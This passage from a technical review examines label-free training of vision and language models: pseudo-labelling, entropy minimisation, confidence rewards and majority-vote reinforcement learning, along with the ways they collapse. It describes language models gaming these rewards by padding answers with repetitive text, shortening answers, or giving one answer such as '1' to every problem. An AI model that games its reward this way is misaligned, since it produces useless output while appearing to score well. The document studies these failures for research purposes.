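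On average, each model performed worse after training on its own pseudo-labels. In the worst case, a task with four classes and five labelled images per class, FixMatch reduced DINOv2's accuracy from 46.7% to 14.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Some methods did better. SoftMatch, which gives less confident labels less weight instead of rejecting them, raised CLIP's average accuracy to 59.7% but lowered DINOv2's to 50.2%.

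These results are less favourable than FixMatch's original ones partly because the tasks are harder, including some that use medical images or require estimating distances. Zhang and colleagues also chose the training settings without any labelled validation images. Their procedure typically scored 2.6 percentage points below the best available settings, which is too little to explain the largest losses.

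The pooled labels came from CLIP and DINOv2, each adapted in two ways, and the student learned from all of them without a threshold. Pooling helps because the models make different mistakes. It also gives each student information from a model with different pretraining, so this is no longer pure self-training.

### Class imbalance in vision-language models

CLIP can label images without any labelled examples by comparing each image with the names of the classes. But it assigns some classes too often, and training on its labels can reinforce this imbalance. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *Handling Imbalanced Pseudolabels for Vision-Language Models* that the errors often come from how CLIP matches images with class names, rather than from the images themselves. In a dataset of satellite photographs, the images of CLIP's five least accurate classes mostly formed tight clusters, but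 CLIP did not match the clusters with the right names.

They identified two causes. In about 5% of the classes, the name matched the wrong images altogether. In about 30%, it did not distinguish the class from similar ones.

A common remedy is to take the same number of pseudo-labels from every class. GRIP, an earlier method that Wang and colleagues tested, starts with the most confident images for each class and adds more in every round. Without human labels, it raised accuracy on the satellite photographs from 54.5% to 70.6%, but lowered accuracy on aircraft types from 17.6% to 15.2%. Taking equal numbers doesn't help when the model matches a class's name to the wrong images, because the method fills that class's quota with those images.

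Wang and colleagues instead looked for clusters that matched no class name well and had a language model write better descriptions of the classes left over. They also changed the loss so that CLIP had to separate similar classes more clearly, especially those it rarely predicted. On the satellite photographs, the new descriptions alone raised accuracy from 68.4% to 72.5%, the changed loss alone raised it to 78.8%, and the two together raised it to 82.0%. The descriptions brought in outside knowledge, but the changed loss improved accuracy using CLIP's own features and predictions.

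Several other recent methods enforce balance between classes. *Training-Free Label Space Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2025) calls this balance the most important aspect of pseudo-labelling and selects the same number of confidently classified images for each predicted class. *RCPN* (2025) penalises uneven predictions, and *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) caps the size of every class at a number based on the average size of the rarest classes.

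Balancing can introduce its own error if the true classes are unequal. In the rare-class example, a cap of 78 labels per class would raise the rare share of the training labels to 50%, and 23% of the rare labels would still be wrong. Requiring 500 labels per class would make at least 80% of the rare labels wrong, since only 100 rare images exist.

The right target is also hard to determine, because the class proportions of the unlabelled data are unknown. *Keep It on a Leash* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids estimating it by adding only reliable pseudo-labels to the labelled set. The class proportions of the training data are then always known, though only as accurately as the added labels allow.

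Some unlabelled images may belong to none of the known classes, so any pseudo-label for them is wrong. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) reports that methods designed for class imbalance perform poorly when such images are present, and *LoFT* (2025) adds a filter for them. A model can still perform well despite these images if it has enough labels. With 1,000 labelled images, FixMatch had an error rate of only 5.17% on a dataset whose unlabelled part included unfamiliar images.

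### Changed image sources

Pseudo-labels are also less reliable when the unlabelled images come from a different source than the labelled ones, such as drawings instead of photographs. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026) tested transfer in both directions between clip art and other artwork. Methods that used only the original classifier and the unlabelled images produced more wrong labels and less trustworthy confidence scores than a method that also used a vision-language model. A confidence threshold helps little in this case because it doesn't remove wrong labels with high confidence scores.

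Pseudo-labels can also be less balanced across classes than true labels. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) found that, on artificially corrupted images, a clustering method assigned no images to some classes, while a method that also used some true labels spread its pseudo-labels more evenly.

Self-training can make a classifier better at handling unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers, it raised the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' largest network from 49.6% to 83.7%. They had an accurate teacher, a large labelled set that stayed in training, and 300 million varied images, advantages that are often missing when a classifier is adapted to a new source.

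Another difficulty is that there are usually no labelled images from the new source to show when training should stop, as *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) points out. The paper's method starts with the most reliable predictions and gradually adds the rest. This reduces early errors but cannot show whether accuracy has begun to fall. In FixMatch's unstable run, only the true labels showed that accuracy had peaked at 45% before dropping to 12%.

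## Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Training on a pseudo-label makes a model more certain of a prediction it has already made. Some methods skip the label and train for certainty directly. Researchers have long done this in image classification, and since 2025 they have also used it to teach language models to reason without answer keys. In both fields, accuracy often rises at first and then falls if training continues.

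### Tent

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adapts a trained classifier to unlabelled test images while the classifier is in use. Its loss is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, averaged over a batch of images.

Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers and trains less than 1% of the parameters. These layers standardise each feature using its mean and standard deviation, then multiply it by a scale γ and add a shift β. Tent recomputes the means and standard deviations from every test batch and takes one gradient step on γ and β to lower the entropy of the network's predictions. The new γ and β apply from the next batch.

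Wang and colleagues chose entropy because low-entropy predictions on corrupted images were more often correct. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, two sets of small photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| New means and standard deviations only | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% |

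Most of the improvement came from the new means and standard deviations, which involve no training on the model's own predictions. Minimising entropy reduced the error by another 3 to 5 percentage points.

It also failed in one test. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and Tent raised this to 79.8%.

### Collapse onto one class

A classifier that labels every image "dog" with probability 1 has zero entropy, and so does a classifier that is certain and always right. Wang and colleagues noted that optimising a single prediction can trivially reduce its entropy to zero by assigning all the probability to the class that is already most likely. They tried to prevent this by optimising parameters shared across whole batches, but changing shared parameters can also push every image towards the same class.

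Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and let z be the log-odds of A for one image. A gradient step on the entropy pushes z away from zero with a force proportional to

z × p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability of A. Now take ten images. The classifier gives six of them a 60% probability of A and the other four a 60% probability of B, and it is right about all ten. If training can only add one shared shift to every image's log-odds, the six A images outweigh the four B images and the shift moves towards A. This brings the B images closer to 50/50, where their pull weakens. Once they cross that point, they pull towards A too. Entropy then falls towards zero while accuracy drops from 100% to 60%.

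Scaling all the log-odds by the same number greater than one would be harmless here, because it lowers entropy without changing any prediction. Tent trains both scales and shifts throughout the network, so either can lower entropy.

### Long streams of test images

Collapse can take a long time to appear. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million corrupted images, ten times as long as the usual benchmark. One corruption gradually faded while another grew stronger, and the difficulty for an unadapted network stayed constant. They count a method as collapsed if its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted network. The table gives average accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50.

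| Method | Usual benchmark | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New means and standard deviations only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA minimises entropy but skips uncertain predictions and those that resemble the average prediction so far. EATA adds a penalty for moving the parameters away from their starting values. RDumb uses ETA's loss and restores the original network every 1,000 steps (64,000 images).

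Updating only the means and standard deviations never caused collapse, so the entropy training must have caused Tent's. ETA beat EATA on the usual benchmark but collapsed on the medium and hard streams. The two methods differ only in EATA's penalty, so staying close to the original network kept EATA from collapsing there. But the penalty wasn't always enough. With a vision transformer on the medium stream, EATA reached 38.5%, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, while RDumb reached 50.2%.

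Resetting works because the benefits of adaptation arrive quickly and the damage builds up slowly. It also doesn't require detecting collapse. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that accuracy drops sharply after each reset, and that one fixed interval is unlikely to suit every stream. Press and colleagues chose their interval by testing on a separate set of corruptions.

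### CLIP-type models

Tent has the same problem with models that match images to text. *CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) tested seven of them. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent raised CLIP's average accuracy from 61.2% to 62.0%, but the effect varied by corruption. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 84.8% on weather effects such as fog and fell from 44.7% to 24.0% on noise. Six of the seven models collapsed on some corruptions, meaning they put more than half of the images in one class. In those cases, the most-predicted class averaged 61% to 96% of predictions, depending on the model, although each class made up only 10% of the images.

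Kang and Guo trace this to CLIP's image features. CLIP represents each image as a vector and picks the class name whose vector is closest in direction. Corruption makes the image vectors more alike. With one kind of noise, their average cosine similarity rose from 0.79 to 0.92. If all the image vectors point in nearly the same direction, CLIP assigns the same class name to every image.

Minimising entropy then makes the bias stronger. If every image in a batch ranks the same class first, that class's average probability is at least

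exp(−average entropy)

because an image's entropy is never smaller than −log of its highest probability. An average entropy of 0.5 guarantees the class at least 61%, and 0.1 guarantees it 90%. By then every image already has the same label, so this bound describes how collapse deepens, and the similarity of the vectors has to explain how it starts.

CAMA, their remedy, replaces entropy with mutual information:

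entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of single predictions

In the ten-image example, labelling every image A with certainty scores 0 − 0 = 0, while the correct six-to-four split scores 0.67 − 0 = 0.67. But if all the predictions are nearly identical, the two terms cancel, whichever class the predictions favour. CAMA therefore also pulls the average prediction towards an estimate of the true class proportions. It makes this estimate before adaptation, from the order in which the model ranks the classes for each image.

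CAMA raised CLIP's accuracy to 79.5% and was the best method in 20 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. When Kang and Guo instead used the model's own average probabilities as the target, accuracy was only 68.0%, because those probabilities already contained the bias. CAMA assumes that each batch is representative, so it needs a memory of past images when similar images arrive together.

*CLIPTTA* (2025) offers a different explanation: entropy is a poor match for CLIP's original training, which contrasted matching and non-matching image-text pairs. It introduces a loss closer to that training. In Kang and Guo's comparison, this loss reached 68.2%, better than Tent but well below CAMA.

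Entropy can also be useful without any training. Some methods adapt CLIP to a single image by making many random crops, keeping those with low-entropy predictions, and then taking a gradient step. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) found that choosing the crops produced almost all of the gain and that the gradient step had no detectable effect.

### Confidence rewards for language models

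A language model makes a new prediction for every token, so there are several ways to score its confidence in a whole answer. Let y be an answer of n tokens, p(y) its probability, pₜ the model's distribution over the vocabulary at position t, and H the entropy. Four common rewards are:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/n) Σₜ KL(uniform ‖ pₜ) |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/n) Σₜ H(pₜ) |
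| Trajectory log-probability | (1/n) log p(y) |
| Sequence probability | p(y) |

He et al. call the third one "trajectory-level entropy". Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), uses self-certainty as its only reward. It samples several answers to each problem and uses their self-certainty scores in GRPO in place of a gold reward.

These rewards sharpen the model's distribution. For trajectory log-probability, the penalised optimum given earlier, old probability × exp(reward/β), becomes

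new probability ∝ p(y)^(1 + 1/(βn))

Among answers of equal length, this is the same as lowering the temperature. With β = 0.04 and n = 100, the power is 1.25, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.8. Repeated rounds therefore narrow the distribution just as repeated low-temperature sampling does.

### Short answers and repetition

He and colleagues compared the four rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tuned the settings separately for each reward. Sequence probability made the answers very short, while token-level entropy and trajectory log-probability led to repetitive text. With self-certainty, the model degraded more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

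The answers are short because the reward is the sequence probability, and each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. With a typical token probability of 0.9, a 60-token answer scores 0.0018 and a 50-token answer scores 0.0052, nearly three times as much. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so it favours the shorter one even if the ten missing tokens contained a necessary step.

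He and colleagues suggest averaging over the length to reduce this bias. But averaging the log-probability gives the trajectory reward, which has its own weakness. Suppose a 100-token answer has an average entropy of 0.5 per token, and the model adds 400 tokens of repetition with an entropy of 0.01 each. The average falls to

(100 × 0.5 + 400 × 0.01) / 500 ≈ 0.11

so the reward rises from −0.5 to −0.11, although the answer is no better. Repeated text is easy to predict, which makes it a cheap source of near-certain tokens. The same calculation applies to trajectory log-probability if the original tokens average −0.5 and the repeated ones −0.01. Sequence probability would fall about 55-fold, which is why that reward leads to short answers instead.

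Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so padding can raise it too. Its slower decline may come from what it measures at each position. With a vocabulary of V tokens,

KL(uniform ‖ p) = −log V − (1/V) Σ log p(v)

Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, however unlikely the token is. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the two leading ones go from 50% and 49% to 98% and 1%. Entropy falls by about 0.63, but self-certainty rises by only about 0.00003. The reward therefore puts little direct pressure on the model to settle on one of the leading tokens. He et al. also point out that a more probable answer doesn't necessarily have higher self-certainty. In their tuning tests, self-certainty was stable partly because it changed little, and accuracy improved less than with some other rewards.

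Self-certainty can still fail badly as a reward. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Intuitor raised the self-certainty of Qwen3-1.7B from 55.03 to 61.54 between steps 30 and 80, while accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell from 73.43% to zero. By the formula, a rise of 6.51 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the tokens in the vocabulary fell by a factor of about 670. Nearly all of those tokens were already implausible, so making them even less likely gives almost no information about whether the answer is right.

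This collapse was much faster than any decline He and colleagues saw with self-certainty in a single pass of about 270 steps. The two experiments used different training problems and different versions of the model, so the slower decline may not carry over to other set-ups.

Lu and colleagues also describe an answer in which the final model repeatedly listed and checked the divisors of 284 but left out 142, even though it had already worked out that 284/2 = 142. This answer had higher self-certainty than the one from the best earlier checkpoint.

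### Confidence and correctness

Confidence rewards assume that a model's more confident answers are more often correct. Measuring calibration tests part of this assumption. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, and expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

A well-calibrated model can still provide a useless reward. If it has 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but every advantage in GRPO is zero. The reward has to separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that state their confidence in words or numbers. Training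 with a calibration reward lowered the calibration error but did not raise AUROC, because the models mostly shifted between a few frequently used confidence values.

Even a good overall AUROC can be misleading, because GRPO only compares answers to the same problem. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. The model is 90% confident in every answer to an easy problem and 50% confident in every answer to a hard one, and it is right that often. AUROC is then about 0.74, but right and wrong answers to the same problem get the same confidence. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* reports a similar gap for images, where entropy ranked correct crops above incorrect ones well overall but did no better than chance on errors that a better choice of crop could have fixed.

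He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with trajectory log-probability as the reward. On 22 of them, training only made the model's most likely answer more likely, whether or not it was correct. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome depended mainly on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct.

### Early gains and later decline

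Sharpening can raise accuracy if the model's most common answer is already right on most problems. Suppose that on each of 100 problems a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time and one alternative 40%. The most common answer is right on 70 problems and the alternative on the other 30. Accuracy rises from 54% to 70% once the model always gives its most common answer, even though it has learned no new mathematics.

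Other early gains come only from better formatting. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several models with three of these rewards. Accuracy usually rose for about 20 steps and then fell. For Qwen2.5-3B, they measured correctness and correct formatting separately on a test of 500 mathematics problems.

| Training step | Correct, right format | Correct, any format | Wrong format |
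|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 | 67 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 | 3 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 | 2 |

The score rose by 28 problems in the first 20 steps, while the number of correct answers fell by two. By step 40 it had fallen by another 28. Zhang and colleagues report 235 correct answers at step 40, but their breakdown shows that 235 is the number of wrong answers.

They link the later decline to a 37% drop in the frequency of words such as "but" and "wait" in Qwen3-1.7B over 80 steps. These words tend to appear where the model is uncertain what comes next. An answer in which the model stops to reconsider therefore has a higher average entropy, and earns a lower reward, than one in which it continues from a mistake.

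The size of the gain also depends on the model. In Lu and colleagues' tests, Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average over 12 benchmarks from 24.0% to 34.5%, close to the 36.1% reached with gold rewards. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average rose only from 24.7% to 24.9%. These scores come from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so choosing when to stop required true answers. Zhang and colleagues likewise found little improvement in models already trained to follow instructions. They attribute this to lower starting entropy, though He and colleagues doubt that entropy is the cause, because in their majority-vote runs the base models started with more entropy and collapsed sooner.

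Sharpening alone doesn't explain a fall to zero. In the 100-problem example, accuracy would reach 70% and stay there. For accuracy to fall further, the model's most likely answers have to change. Repetition and brevity can cause this because they raise confidence on every problem, whatever the right answer is, much as the shared shift lowered entropy for every image.

Lu and colleagues tried to make self-certainty harder to raise in this way. They sort each answer's tokens from most to least certain and compare answers in ten windows of tokens. An answer beats another if it is more certain in at least eight windows, and it earns a reward of 1 only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. Answers that are too short are left out of the update. Very high certainty on a few tokens is no longer enough, although padding could still work if it made four fifths of the tokens nearly certain.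 On Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on the training problems fell from 75.2% midway through training to 71.1% at the end. With Intuitor, it fell from 68.6% to 24.6%.

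## Rewarding agreement among a model's own answers

Consistent answers are another sign of a model's confidence, so researchers can reward agreement instead of token probabilities. Majority-vote training samples several solutions to each problem and rewards those that reach the most common final answer. The vote ignores wording, so shortening a solution or padding it with predictable text doesn't increase the reward. A model can still earn the full reward if its solutions agree on a wrong answer.

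### From votes to rewards

Two versions of the method appeared in 2025. *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the test problems without their answers. Shafayat and colleagues mostly used separate training problems for their version, Self-Rewarded Training. Both methods give a reward of 1 to every solution that matches the vote and 0 to the rest, update the model once, and use the updated model's answers for the vote on the next batch.

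Shafayat and colleagues exclude solutions without a readable answer from the vote, and drop the problem if no solution has one. A problem on which all the solutions agree also provides no training signal, because every advantage is zero.

Voting gives useful labels when the vote is right more often than a single solution, which Shafayat and colleagues call a positive generation-verification gap. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, a vote among 32 solutions is right well over 90% of the time because the wrong answers split the remaining votes. The gap also exists in practice. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, He and colleagues found that the vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 33.2% with two samples to 49.2% with 32 and 50.8% with 1,024.

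Majority voting uses a model's most common answer as the label, but that answer can be wrong, and the label does not show how close the vote was. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for discarding this information, since a split of 17 to 15 produces the same label as one of 31 to 1. Majority voting also needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics better than essays. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes MM-UPT, which extends the method to models that reason about images.

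### Sharpening on one problem

Let p be the probability that the model's solution to a problem ends in the majority answer. Under the penalised optimum, each solution's probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled. Solutions with the majority answer have a reward of 1 and the others 0, so

new p = p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

Dividing by 1 − new p gives a simpler form:

new p / (1 − new p) = exp(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

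Each full update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). With β = 1, a majority answer with a share of 0.40 rises to 0.64 after one update, 0.83 after two, and 0.93 after three. The update doesn't depend on correctness, so a wrong majority answer gains share as quickly as a right one.

He and colleagues proved that p converges to 1 under two assumptions. The first is that the same answer wins the vote in every round. The second is that every update makes real progress, which in the proof means covering at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. If that fraction is always η, the probability of all other answers eventually shrinks each round by a factor of about

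1 − η × (1 − exp(−1/β))

With β = 1, this factor is 0.37 for full updates and 0.94 for updates that go a tenth of the way. Smaller updates delay the result without changing it. In the limit, solutions with the majority answer keep their original relative odds, so the model could still produce many different solutions that reach that answer.

The penalty does not prevent this convergence because, in the theorem, it measures each update's distance from the current model, not the original one. If it always measured distance from the original model and the label stayed the same, a share of 0.40 would rise only to 0.64 when β = 1.

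He et al. checked the theorem by training on four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. The winning answer to each problem never changed. Its share started between 7% and 15%, depending on the problem, and reached at least 98.5% by step 50. On one problem, the share rose from 12.7% to 39.4% in the first ten steps and passed 90% by step 20. Over that whole run, the answer's odds grew by about 18% per step. The word "majority" is misleading here, since at least 84% of the samples initially disagreed with the winning answer.

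Shafayat and colleagues build partly on *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2025), in which Huang, Block and colleagues proposed that self-improvement is a form of sharpening. There, the model scores its own responses, typically by the probability of each complete response. Voting instead adds up the probabilities of all solutions with the same answer. If a model can reach the right answer in 40 ways with a probability of 1% each, and a wrong answer in one way with a probability of 5%, scoring complete responses favours the wrong answer, while voting favours the right one because its probabilities add up to 40%. Huang and colleagues also take the scores from the starting model, whereas in majority-vote training the model that supplies the labels keeps changing.

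### Too few samples or a wrong favourite

The theorem's first assumption can fail because the majority answer in a small sample may not be the model's most likely answer. If a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, B still wins 29% of majority votes over seven samples. When B wins, training makes it more likely, and a few such votes can make it more likely than A.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separated this sampling error from a second kind, in which the model's preferred answer is itself wrong. For a problem with two possible answers, let V be the probability that the majority vote differs from the model's preferred answer. The label is wrong with probability V if the preferred answer is right, and with probability 1 − V if the preferred answer is wrong. The table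 applies this to the 60/40 model.

| Samples in the vote | Wrong label if A is correct | Wrong label if B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 29% | 71% |
| 31 | 13% | 87% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

More samples remove the first kind of error and make the second more certain. Wang and colleagues proved that

V ≤ exp(−2m × (q − ½)²)

where m is the number of samples and q is the probability of the correct answer. The bound is loose. At m = 31 and q = 0.6 it gives 54%, compared with an actual 13%, but it shows that sampling error falls exponentially. Over many problems, the share of wrong labels approaches the share of problems on which the model prefers a wrong answer. The votes do not reveal which problems these are, since 31 matching answers out of 32 look the same in either case.

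Experiments disagree about whether drawing more samples per problem makes training more stable. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on 83 competition problems and found that going from 16 samples to 64 made both the labels and the test accuracy steadier. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems and found that more samples made it collapse sooner. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, but lasted the full pass through the data with eight or fewer. They suggest that more samples strengthen the majority signal, although the factor exp(1/β) in their formula does not depend on the number of samples. A simpler explanation is that when the model prefers a wrong answer, a vote among a few samples sometimes rewards the right one by luck, while a vote among many rarely does. This is still a guess, because the two experiments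 differed in many other ways.

Rewarding agreement can reinforce a model's preference for wrong answers. In a run by Wang and colleagues on AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct began with an accuracy of 0.8%, and almost none of the labels chosen by majority vote were correct at any point in training. Agreement among its answers still rose to nearly 100%, and its accuracy fell to zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which training rewards a popular wrong answer and so increases its share of each later vote.

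Such failures were a minority in Wang and colleagues' tests. They trained five models on each of six benchmarks and measured accuracy at the end of training rather than at the best checkpoint. TTRL raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations and lowered it in four, and training collapsed in the other three. Two of the collapses were on AIME 2025, where both models had started below 1%. The third was with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a set of university-level mathematics questions, where it had started at 43.5%, so collapse is not limited to models that start with very low accuracy.

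A method that rewards low entropy collapsed in 11 of the same 30 combinations. It sampled eight solutions per problem while TTRL sampled 32, but both trained on eight, so the comparison gives some support to rewarding agreement over confidence.

The AIME 2024 scores also suggest how far the sharpening went. Wang and colleagues averaged accuracy over 32 solutions to each of the 30 problems, so a score need not correspond to a whole number of problems. But four of the five TTRL scores did: 3.3%, 13.3%, 16.7% and 20.0% correspond to 1, 4, 5 and 6 problems out of 30. We would expect this if the models gave the same answer in all 32 solutions to each problem.

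### Early gains

If the theorem held for each problem separately, a model's final accuracy would equal the starting model's vote accuracy. Actual runs can end well above or far below that.

He et al. applied TTRL to two models on AIME 2024 and compared the trained models' single-solution accuracy with the original models' vote accuracy.

| Model | Original model, vote among 1,024 | After TTRL, single solution |
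|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

Training must therefore have changed the most common answer on some problems from wrong to right, which the theorem's first assumption rules out. He et al. conclude that TTRL improves the model's ability and not just its consistency. The evidence is weak, because 17 percentage points on this test is about five problems. Shafayat et al. compared votes before and after training on the test problems and found only limited gains, which were larger on larger test sets.

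The improvement also carries over to problems outside the training set. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of problems and tested it on three competitions it had not trained on. Majority-vote training matched the peak accuracy of training with gold rewards when the model trained on 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset or on 919 older AIME problems. At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy.

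### Later collapse

The third collection was DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems. Accuracy initially rose as fast as with gold rewards, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then declined, while accuracy with gold rewards kept improving. Peak accuracy was about 75% of the final accuracy with gold rewards. The decline cannot have come from repeating problems, because one pass through DAPO takes nearly 1,100 steps at 16 problems per step, and the decline started before the first pass was complete.

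Easier data delayed the decline. On MATH, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes through the data, or about 1,500 steps. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on hard problems a model can become consistent more easily than it can learn the mathematics. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH.

He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. By default, they used eight samples per problem, a temperature of 1.0, one update per 64 problems and no KL penalty. The table shows the effect of changing one setting at a time.

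| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| 64 small updates per batch instead of one | Collapse within 20 steps |
| Temperature of 0.6 or 0.8 | Labels became unstable early |
| Temperature of 1.2 | Stable for longer, but lower peak accuracy |
| KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 | Collapse about 40 steps later |

Splitting a batch into many updates is harmful because the model keeps changing while the solutions and votes stay the same. By the last update, the solutions and votes come from the model as it was 63 updates earlier.

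He and colleagues say the KL penalty has a weak effect because it conflicts with the reward, making training less steady. The penalty's coefficient, β, may also have been too small. With β = 0.005, the formula allows the odds of the majority answer to grow by a factor of exp(200), even if the reference is always the original model.

When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. They argue that this rise and fall is a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem. The evidence is strong for this model and dataset, but other runs in the same paper did not collapse, including runs on very small training sets and one with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model fine-tuned on the reasoning of a much larger one. These runs may have been too short to show a late collapse, but they do not support the claim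 that collapse always happens.

Results also vary by subject. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained several models on 1,024 problems in mathematics, science or graph puzzles. They kept only problems that the model solved in at least one but not all of 16 attempts. Among the models they tested, majority voting produced lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved at science at first but collapsed after 500 steps.

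This success rate is much lower than the 23 of 30 that Wang and colleagues report. One likely reason is that they trained and tested on the same problems. A model can then score well by settling on the answer it gives most often to each problem, whereas Rahman and colleagues' models had to learn something that carried over to new problems.

### One answer to every question

The theorem describes a model that settles on one answer per problem, but in the worst collapses the model gives the same answer to every problem.

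After 1,200 training steps on DAPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 1 to every problem that Shafayat and colleagues gave it. One problem asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. The correct answer is 8. Before training, the model began a sensible solution, noting that the square root of 2023 is about 44.98 and that the number being squared must be divisible by 5. After training, it wrote only the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1.

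Other models can fail in the same way. In Rahman and colleagues' science run, Qwen2.5-3B moved towards a single output that maximised agreement. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

A model that gives the same answer to every problem earns the highest possible reward, because its solutions to each problem always match. A model that solved every problem correctly would earn the same reward, but it would have to use the content of each problem to do so. Once all the answers match, every advantage is zero, so the vote no longer changes the model. Resampling also stops changing the distribution once only one category remains, but here the reward pushes the model towards that end state.

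The theorem cannot explain how one answer spreads to unrelated problems, because it treats each problem separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding an answer to one problem can make that answer more likely on others.

In Shafayat and colleagues' run, the reward and the KL divergence both jumped when accuracy collapsed. But a high reward alone does not indicate a collapse. When they trained on the easiest third of DAPO, the reward quickly rose to about 0.9, and accuracy on other problems did not fall during three passes.

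Entropy can also be misleading. The collapsed model's final answers had almost no entropy, but the text before them was close to random, so that text had very high entropy per token. In He and colleagues' runs, entropy per token fell during training. Monitoring how much final answers vary across problems that should have different answers would detect both kinds of collapse.

Training can collapse even when the labels stay fixed. In a test by He and colleagues, the researchers sampled eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems, fixed the rewards with a single majority vote on each problem, and made 1,024 small updates on the same solutions. The majority-vote reward reached 1, while accuracy on three competitions fell to zero. Shafayat and colleagues also fixed the labels in advance, using votes from the original model, but they sampled new solutions at every step, and training stayed stable.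 Reusing old solutions may therefore have caused the collapse in the first test.

### The Model Collapse Step

Models collapse at different speeds. In He and colleagues' tests, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while the DeepSeek model stayed stable throughout. They propose using the speed of collapse to judge which models would benefit most from ordinary training with gold rewards.

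The Model Collapse Step is the step of majority-vote training at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of solutions whose majority-vote reward equals their gold reward. It can be high even when the vote is wrong. If three of eight solutions agree on a wrong answer and the other five give different wrong answers, those five correctly get a reward of 0, so reward accuracy is 62.5%. It reaches zero only when the majority answer is wrong and no solution gives a different wrong answer, for example when all eight give the same wrong answer. A value below 1% across many problems therefore means that the vote is almost always wrong and that the model's wrong solutions to each problem nearly all agree.

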